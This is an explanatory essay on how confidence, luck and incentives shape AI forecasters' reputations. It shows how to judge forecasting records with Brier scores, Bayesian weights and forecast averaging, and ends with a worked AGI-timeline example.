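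Tetlock thinks overconfident experts get more attention because they are more quotable, and they may also seek it more. He imagines a television producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that fundamentalists will soon seize power in Saudi Arabia. The other lists forces on both sides and concludes that probably not much will change.

The experts who predicted dramatic change had especially poor records. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reports that "boomsters" gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while "doomsters" gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. If every forecast had used exactly those probabilities, the average Brier penalty would have been about 0.38 for the boomsters and 0.44 for the doomsters, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

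It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI. Bryan Caplan, the economist who lost the bet about his exams, argues in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock made experts look more ignorant than they are by leaving out questions they would have found too easy. A bigger problem is that dramatic forecasts failed in Tetlock's study partly because politics usually changes slowly, whereas AI has changed fast. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, famous company leaders came closer than little-known superforecasters, the opposite of Tetlock's result, though the comparison covered only 18 months of rapid progress.

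### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone tested it in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the other's were too extreme.

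Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes a version with 24 stocks, in which both advisers were right about the same number of stocks. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. An adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

A scoring rule would have reversed the advisers' ranking. Suppose both are right about the direction 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 95% sure. The first adviser's average Brier penalty is 0.21 and the second's is 0.27, where lower is better.

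In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied what happens when advisers compete for customers. In each of eight rounds, volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they saw how sure each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. (Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces an early account.)

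The more confident advisers found more buyers, so the advisers made their answers increasingly precise. Ariely stresses in a summary of the experiment that the answers did not become more accurate. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. When each buyer had only one adviser and chose whether to buy, the answers did not grow more precise. Advisers were overconfident even then, but competition made them more so.

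Trusting confident advisers is often sensible, because people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. This stops working when advisers know that people prefer confident advice.

Forecasters may exaggerate even when they judge the odds correctly. LeCompte summarizes a 2007 paper in which Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed mathematically that forecasters who want to beat one another can rationally state extreme probabilities. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that an event has a 30% chance, and only the most accurate one wins a prize. If everyone says 30%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a draw. A forecaster who says 100% instead wins outright if the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 30%, even though their expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.70. Public attention works a little like this prize, because people remember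 whoever came closest to predicting a surprising event and forget most of the others.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of audiences is an analysis of how many followers people gained while making public predictions. Accuracy brought slightly more followers, but confidence had nearly three times the effect, according to Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*. The predictions were not about AI, and confident people may also have been more entertaining in other ways.

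### How a spectacular hit can be a bad sign

Audiences also look for forecasters who have predicted something nobody else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed that such a success can indicate poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to every hint predicts them often and so gets more of them right.

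Suppose inflation jumps in 10 out of 100 quarters. A cautious forecaster predicts a jump only when the evidence is strong, and an excitable one predicts a jump at any hint of trouble.

| In 100 quarters | Cautious forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps predicted | 4 | 40 |
| Correct predictions of a jump | 3 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1 | 32 |
| Jumps missed | 7 | 2 |
| Total errors | 8 | 34 |

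The excitable forecaster correctly predicts more than twice as many jumps as the other forecaster but makes over four times as many errors. Someone who never predicted a jump would make only 10 errors. If the two types are equally common, the worse type makes 8 of every 11 correct predictions of a jump.

Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the *Wall Street Journal*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly called six unusual events, more than anyone else, was off by 41.5% on average, while the others were off by 17.4%. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods,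 as Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* also notes.

Tetlock saw something similar among his political experts. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions but did clearly worse than foxes on average. But Denrell doesn't think every celebrated forecaster is just lucky. He considers Nate Silver, who called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 American presidential election, a good predictor because his forecasts were much like other people's but more precise.

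Denrell and Fang define forecasting ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts, which treats a false alarm and a missed jump as equally bad. For someone preparing for a dangerous event, a missed jump may be worse. In the example, the excitable forecaster is more useful if a missed jump is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. People who worry about AI could reasonably prefer that forecaster, but they would have to put up with four false alarms for every correct alarm.

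The comparison also requires many forecasts from each person. Nobody can tell from a single early date for AGI whether the person who published it is cautious or excitable.

### Looking calm in a room full of smoke

Confidence may impress the public, but professionals can also lose face by sounding alarmed. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on AI opens with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

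Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students. In five of them, nobody reacted even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reacting as a student alone, somebody would have reacted in about 98% of groups ($1-0.25^3$), but somebody did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, though.

Yudkowsky thinks the students didn't want to look frightened, so each tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who seemed calm too. He argues that a fire alarm gets people moving mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is.

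Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never have an equivalent of the fire alarm, because people could always dispute whether a particular advance meant that AGI was close. He also guessed that the researchers on a panel he questioned had called AGI distant partly to win approval from an audience tired of hype. One reader of his essay argued instead that people obey fire alarms because schools drill children to do so, which suggests that practice matters as well as the permission an alarm gives people to leave.

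Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought their forecasts were close to the typical researcher's, although the dates they gave varied widely. Perhaps researchers rarely discuss their dates frankly, or have never compared them.

The experiment shows that people take cues from one another, but those cues aren't always to stay calm. A researcher may be embarrassed to say 2030 among colleagues who expect AGI in 2060, and just as reluctant to say 2045 in an office where most people expect it in 2028.

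### "30% by 2030" as a headline

Journalists usually need a simpler message than a probability. If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, one editor can fairly write that it may come within four years and another that it probably won't, leaving their readers with opposite impressions of the same forecast. The forecaster also gains little from being careful, because if AGI arrives by 2030, people are more likely to praise somebody who said it definitely would.

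A definite date can also help company leaders attract investors and recruits. But a flat denial is just as easy to quote. Gary Marcus was at least as emphatic as Eric Schmidt when he called Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians "pure fantasy".

Forecasts stated as probabilities do sometimes make headlines, especially when the event is frightening or the forecaster is famous. One news report on the AI Impacts surveys led with a 5% chance of human extinction, which is more exciting than a phrase like "30% by 2030". Digg put Shane Legg's 65% for "Minimal AGI" in its title.

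### When listeners punish overconfidence

Confidence can also backfire. In experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people read about eyewitnesses who turned out to have made a mistake. Confident witnesses lost much more credibility than hesitant ones.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied when people punish misplaced confidence and when they fall for it. They asked 184 people to guess weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight after each one. On a five-point credibility scale, confident advisers who were right scored 4.00, compared with 3.67 for hesitant ones who were right. Among advisers who were wrong, the hesitant ones scored higher, at 2.84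 compared with 2.23 for the confident ones.

In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser had been right. They measured how far each person moved from their first guess towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
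|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant, but the one in the first row could easily be due to chance. When the information cost a lottery ticket, 53% of people with a hesitant adviser bought the information at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. So people were less likely to check the confident advisers, whose confidence most needed checking. Those who bought the information gave confident and hesitant advice almost equal weight.

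Forecasts of AGI resemble the second row, because nobody will know for years whether most of the dates were right. Records on benchmarks are more like the third row. Anyone can check them, but it takes time to find old forecasts and work out exactly what the forecasters predicted.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people like confident advisers but don't mind uncertain advice, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). A forecaster can therefore say "there is a 60% chance" in a firm voice without losing much of the audience. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later discussed evidence that advisers may exaggerate on purpose because they expect to benefit.

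In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues similarly found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced people's trust only slightly, while expressing the uncertainty in words reduced it somewhat more. They tested factual claims about the present, such as unemployment figures, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems predictable. A forecaster who writes for such readers might gain from admitting doubt.

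### Does this happen with AI forecasters?

No published study seems to have measured which AI forecasters get the most press coverage or the largest audiences. The claim that confident ones do is therefore an analogy from studies of political experts, financial advisers and people guessing weights. The analogy is plausible because AI forecasters also compete for attention and their most important forecasts are hard to check. But many of the experiments used students and fictional advisers, and readers of long essays about AI may be more reflective than most people.

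*AI 2027* fits the analogy only in part. It put a year in its title and told a vivid story, both of which the research suggests attract attention. But it also came with published models and probabilities, and its authors later graded their own predictions. It was a fairly good forecast that reached a very wide readership, though it's hard to tell whether readers came for the evidence, the story or Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation from 2021. Many of them remembered mainly the year in the title, which was earlier than the authors' own median estimates.

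## How to test a record and weigh a forecaster

A newcomer can judge forecasters by their past predictions rather than by how confident they sound. This takes some care, because most well-known AI forecasters have a few famous predictions but no proper record.

### What counts as a record

A useful record meets six conditions:

1. The forecaster published each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, somewhere that shows the date.
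2. Each forecast has a number, either a probability or a range with the chance that the outcome will fall inside it.
3. A rule written in advance says what will count as "yes".
4. The record includes the misses. If someone makes thirty predictions and reposts the best three, readers learn nothing about the other 27.
5. It compares the forecasts with a baseline.
6. Somebody else did the scoring, since people can be as generous to themselves as Ray Kurzweil was.

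Hardly any individual AI forecaster meets all six. Daniel Kokotajlo's numerical predictions for 2025 come close, but he and a co-author graded them themselves.

AI Forecast Ledger does several of these things well. It publishes a grading rule for each prediction, links to archived sources, keeps a dated history of its verdicts and has two AI models check the verdicts blind. But two of its verdicts show how much the result depends on the grading rule. Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but the site grades his prediction by whether demand for radiologists fell. Their number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the site counts the prediction as a miss, regardless of how well the software performed. The site's only hit is the Olympiad gold medal, which it lists under Eliezer Yudkowsky's name even though he had thought it unlikely.

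The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one hit in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Any list of famous predictions has this problem. Suppose a group of perfectly calibrated forecasters call 1,000 different events 10% likely. About 100 will happen and 900 won't. A critic could fill a book with the failures, an admirer could fill one with the successes, and both books would be accurate. Lists of experts who said "never" and lists of founders who said "next year" mislead in the same way, because readers can't see how many forecasts were left out.

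Even a clear rule needs a stable measurement. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) finds that, in the data behind such forecasts, new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale, testing procedures change, and many repeated observations come from a few sources. Companies can also influence a score. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned model, substantially different from the one it released, on a public leaderboard. A careful question therefore specifies the test's version, its procedure and who must run it.

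### How much luck can explain

Suppose 1,000 people each pick a year at random from a 20-year window, and a breakthrough comes somewhere in the middle. About 150 of them will have come within a year of it, including about 50 who named the exact year and could truthfully claim to have predicted it.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 really know something and come within a year half the time. They produce five of the near-hits and the other 990 people produce about 149, so only 3% of the people with a near-hit know anything. If everyone then guesses the date of a second, unrelated breakthrough, about 10% of those who come close both times are knowledgeable. After three it is 27%. So even three near-hits in a row would more likely be luck, unless knowledgeable forecasters are more common than one in a hundred. (Denrell and Fang's research suggests that people with spectacular hits may even be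 worse than average.)

Probabilities reveal more about a forecaster than single predicted years, but it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. On questions that are close to even, the error worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves each question's score by about 0.1. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

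Nobody knows the true chances, so in practice an observer has to compare two people with each other. If their probabilities typically differ by $\delta$ and they answer $N$ separate questions, luck alone will rarely produce a gap in their average Brier scores larger than

$$\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a typical difference of 0.1, the gap must exceed 0.02 over 100 questions, 0.03 over the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, and 0.09 over five questions. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, once won his department's World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up, his head of department, had copied the bookmakers' odds.

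The problem gets worse as more people take part. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 people, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, someone five points more accurate than their opponent won about three times in four. But the winner of the full contest was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the very best almost never won. The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate people's answers scatter around the truth, and among so many people, a few will happen to err in the right direction on most questions.

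The result depends partly on how Aldous set up the simulation. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, winners came more often from near the top. He also assumed that people err independently, but real forecasters who read the same news tend to err in the same direction.

Forecasting skill persists in real tournaments. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a four-season geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. People's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, which accounts for about half the differences between them. The measure also depended on how many questions people answered, so some of this correlation may reflect steady participation. But past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast,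 which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. A good record is therefore a strong reason to expect someone's next hundred forecasts to be good on average, but only a weak reason to believe any single forecast, such as a date for AGI.

Many people who write about AI have no forecasting record, so an observer can judge only their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model look for sixty patterns in over 55,000 written explanations of forecasts, such as using past cases to estimate a chance or reducing a complicated situation to a single cause. The patterns predicted accuracy, but they were better for identifying weak forecasters than for picking out the best. Human readers did worse than the model on the same material, and they gave much higher marks to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. An observer therefore has good reason to ignore someone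 who argues badly, but not to trust someone just because their argument is long and impressive.

### Weighting forecasters by Bayes' rule

An observer who doesn't want to choose a single forecaster can divide their trust among several. Let $w_i$ be the share of trust that forecaster $i$ starts with, and $p_i$ the probability that this forecaster gave to what then happened. Bayes' rule gives the new share:

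$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

Each forecaster's new share is their old share times the probability they gave to the actual outcome, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. If two forecasters start with half each, and one gave 60% to the actual outcome while the other gave 20%, their new shares are 75% and 25%.

In the 2022 tournament, for example, domain experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters to each of the four AI results. The experts' probability was about 2.3 times the superforecasters' for MATH, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the Olympiad gold medal. Multiplying these ratios gives 65, so an observer who began by trusting both groups equally would then give the experts more than 98% of the weight.

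That is far too much, because all four results reflect the same surprise about language models. Suppose, as a rough model, that the experts gave fast progress a 30% chance and the superforecasters gave it 10%. If progress is fast, each of the four results has an 80% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 2% chance. The experts' overall probability for any one result is then 25% and the superforecasters' is 10%, very close to the averages that the Forecasting Research Institute reported. But the probability of all four results is 12.3% for the experts and 4.1% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only 3. Once the first result has shown that progress was fast, the other three add almost no evidence about which group to trust.

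In real cases, nobody knows exactly how much the results overlap. A simple approach is to estimate how many separate pieces of evidence they amount to and raise the typical ratio (here the geometric mean, 2.8) to that power.

| Separate pieces of evidence | Combined ratio | Experts' weight, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8 | 74% |
| Two | 8 | 89% |
| Four | 65 | 98% |

The first row seems closest to the truth. The experts deserve more weight than the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, perhaps three times as much, but the superforecasters still deserve some.

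If progress slowed, the weight should move back toward the superforecasters only gradually, because neither group would be very surprised. In the same rough model, the experts gave slow progress a 70% chance and the superforecasters gave it 90%, so a slow period would multiply the experts' odds by 0.78 and lower their weight from 75% to 70%. If both groups kept the same views, the experts' weight would fall below half after five slow periods in a row.

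The rule penalizes extreme claims even more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 10% gains a factor of only 1.11 in weight if the event doesn't happen, but loses a factor of 100 if it does. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses all weight permanently. MacKay's colleagues saw this happen when they switched to a logarithmic score, which works in the same way. Near the end of the tournament, some players put 100% on outcomes that didn't happen and finished with a score of minus infinity.

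### From one year to ten

In their review of AGI forecasting, which RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues propose deliberately building records of this kind. Organizers would run frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, track every forecaster's accuracy, and use the results to weight the same people's long-range predictions. Standard wording would reduce differences caused only by how questions are phrased. The review is a synthesis with little new data, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers checked.

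The review itself acknowledges that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. It calls reliably extending weights from one kind of question to the other an open problem. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The 2022 tournament offers little help, since accuracy on its short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk.

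Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to double every year and another expects it to grow 2.2-fold. After one year their forecasts are only 10% apart, and ordinary measurement noise could easily hide which was better. After ten years they differ by a factor of 2.6, so a one-year test can miss the disagreement that matters most over a decade.

Using benchmark forecasts to judge AGI forecasts is harder still. Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. The scores then give us no reason to trust one more than the other, because Bayes' rule shifts trust only between people who gave different probabilities to what happened. A useful tournament would need questions on which people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late disagree now. One might be how much routine work AI companies hand over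 to their own models.

Building a long enough record also takes time. A tournament that settled 50 questions every six months would need four years to reach the 400 in MacKay's calculation, and longer if the results overlapped as much as those of 2022. If the earliest AGI dates are right, the records would be ready too late, and Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their proposals wouldn't matter in that case.

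Forecasts can also change what happens. Chip companies planned around Moore's law, so it succeeded partly because people worked to make it come true. A company leader's forecast about the company's own products may have the same advantage, but that advantage wouldn't carry over to events the company doesn't control.

Short records are still useful because they can at least help identify people who are badly wrong about the present. But when the question is about events ten years away, an observer should adjust the weights based on them less than the formula suggests.

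### Average, weight or follow

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to give everyone equal weight. The average has a mathematical advantage over the people in it. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and the outcome $x$ is 1 or 0, then

$$(\bar p-x)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-x)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

When forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts gets a lower penalty than they do on average, and the difference equals the variance of their forecasts. If one person says 20% and another says 60%, their penalties average 0.40 if the event happens, while a forecast of 40% gets 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.20 and 0.16. The average forecast won't usually beat the best person in the group, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

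Weighting people by their records should improve a group's forecast, and sometimes it does. David Budescu and Eva Chen devised one method in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015). They measured how much each person improved the group's forecast, rather than scoring each person alone, and dropped everyone who made it worse. With 1,233 people and almost 200 events, this beat the unweighted average. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) then applied the method to a geopolitical tournament that ran for several years. Karvetski and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing the first thirty forecasts on a question with only the best-ranked twenty or ten. The clearest gains came from ranking the people rather than the individual forecasts. The median of all thirty was harder to improve on than the mean, because a few wild forecasts affect the median less.

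Yet evidence from economics and other fields gives little support for elaborate weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), which reviews over fifty years of research, reports that few schemes beat a simple average. Weights are estimated from past results, and when the history is short, errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) also treats the simple mean as the natural benchmark. It cites evidence that dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging helps when people disagree a lot, as they do about AGI.

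Weighting forecasters by their records worked in tournaments with hundreds of similar questions and many forecasts from each person. AI forecasters usually have only a handful of resolved questions, and the same surprise can affect most of them. An observer should therefore start with equal weights and move only part of the way towards weights based on the forecasters' records.

An average of forecasts can also be too close to 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that weighted averages are not the best way to combine forecasts from people who hold different information. Suppose an event looked 50% likely, and two people then each found separate evidence that raised their own estimate to 70%. Their combined estimate should be about 84%, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. But if both had read the same blog post, it should stay at 70%. AI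 forecasters mostly read the same sources, so there is little reason to push their average further from 50%.

Following one person makes sense only if that person leads other forecasters by a wide margin across many separate questions. Winning a big tournament isn't enough, as Aldous's simulation shows, and neither is one early prediction that came true.

AI systems may soon have the longest forecasting records, because they can answer far more questions than a person. That makes it much easier to separate skill from luck. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions drawn from prediction platforms. However, the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the comparison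 relies on an extrapolation, and ForecastBench doesn't test AGI dates. Systems built on similar models also probably make similar mistakes, so ten of them shouldn't count as ten independent opinions.

### A futurist, a skeptic and a forecaster

Suppose an observer wants the probability that by the end of 2030 a single AI system will be able to do nearly any job a person can do remotely, as judged by a named panel. A futurist says 80%, a skeptic says 3%, and a forecaster who has done well in geopolitical tournaments says 30%. The simple average is 38%.

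The futurist is famous for saying that AI would prove a great theorem in 2026. The prediction came true, but it is a single hit with no probability attached, and many people were naming years, so the observer ignores it. The skeptic has announced every January for ten years that AGI won't arrive that year. All ten predictions were right, but the "no change" baseline was right just as often. The forecaster has a real tournament record, but it covers elections and wars rather than AI. The observer therefore gives all three equal starting weights.

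All three also gave probabilities for the same four questions, which have since resolved. (People rarely answer the same questions in practice, so this may be the hardest condition to meet.) AI passed a difficult benchmark and solved a well-known open problem, but it did not replace a tenth of call-center staff or push economic growth above 5%. The table shows the probability each person gave to each actual outcome.

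| | Futurist | Skeptic | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed the benchmark | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| AI solved the open problem | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Geometric mean for capability | 73% | 10% | 39% |
| AI did not replace a tenth of call-center staff | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Growth stayed at or below 5% | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Geometric mean for effects | 39% | 96% | 87% |
| Product of the two means | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
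| New weight | 40% | 13% | 47% |

The observer treats the two capability results as one piece of evidence and the two results about effects as another, because each pair probably has a common cause. The futurist did best on capability and worst on effects, and the skeptic did the reverse. The forecaster was never the best on a question but gets the most weight because they were never badly wrong.

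With these weights, the combined probability is

$$0.40\times0.80+0.13\times0.03+0.47\times0.30\approx 46\%.$$

Four questions are very few and the deadline is years away, so the observer moves only halfway from the simple average of 38% to the weighted figure of 46%, which gives 42%.

Someone else could reasonably get a different number. Perhaps only the first two results should count, since the question is about capability. The futurist would then have most of the weight, and the weighted figure would be 58%. The argument for keeping the other two is that they test whether a person exaggerates what a better benchmark score means for real work, and the panel will be judging real jobs. Choosing halfway is also a judgment. But these choices leave the answer between 38% and 58%, well away from both the futurist's 80% and the skeptic's 3%.

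The observer should also update the weights as results come in. Suppose progress slows in 2027 and AI fails to reach a milestone that the futurist had called 80% likely, the forecaster 40% and the skeptic 10%. They had therefore given this failure probabilities of 20%, 60% and 90%. The futurist's weight drops from 40% to 16%, the skeptic's rises to 25%, and the forecaster's rises to 59%. The weighted figure becomes 31%, and the midpoint between it and the simple average is 35%, even if none of the three has changed their mind about 2030.
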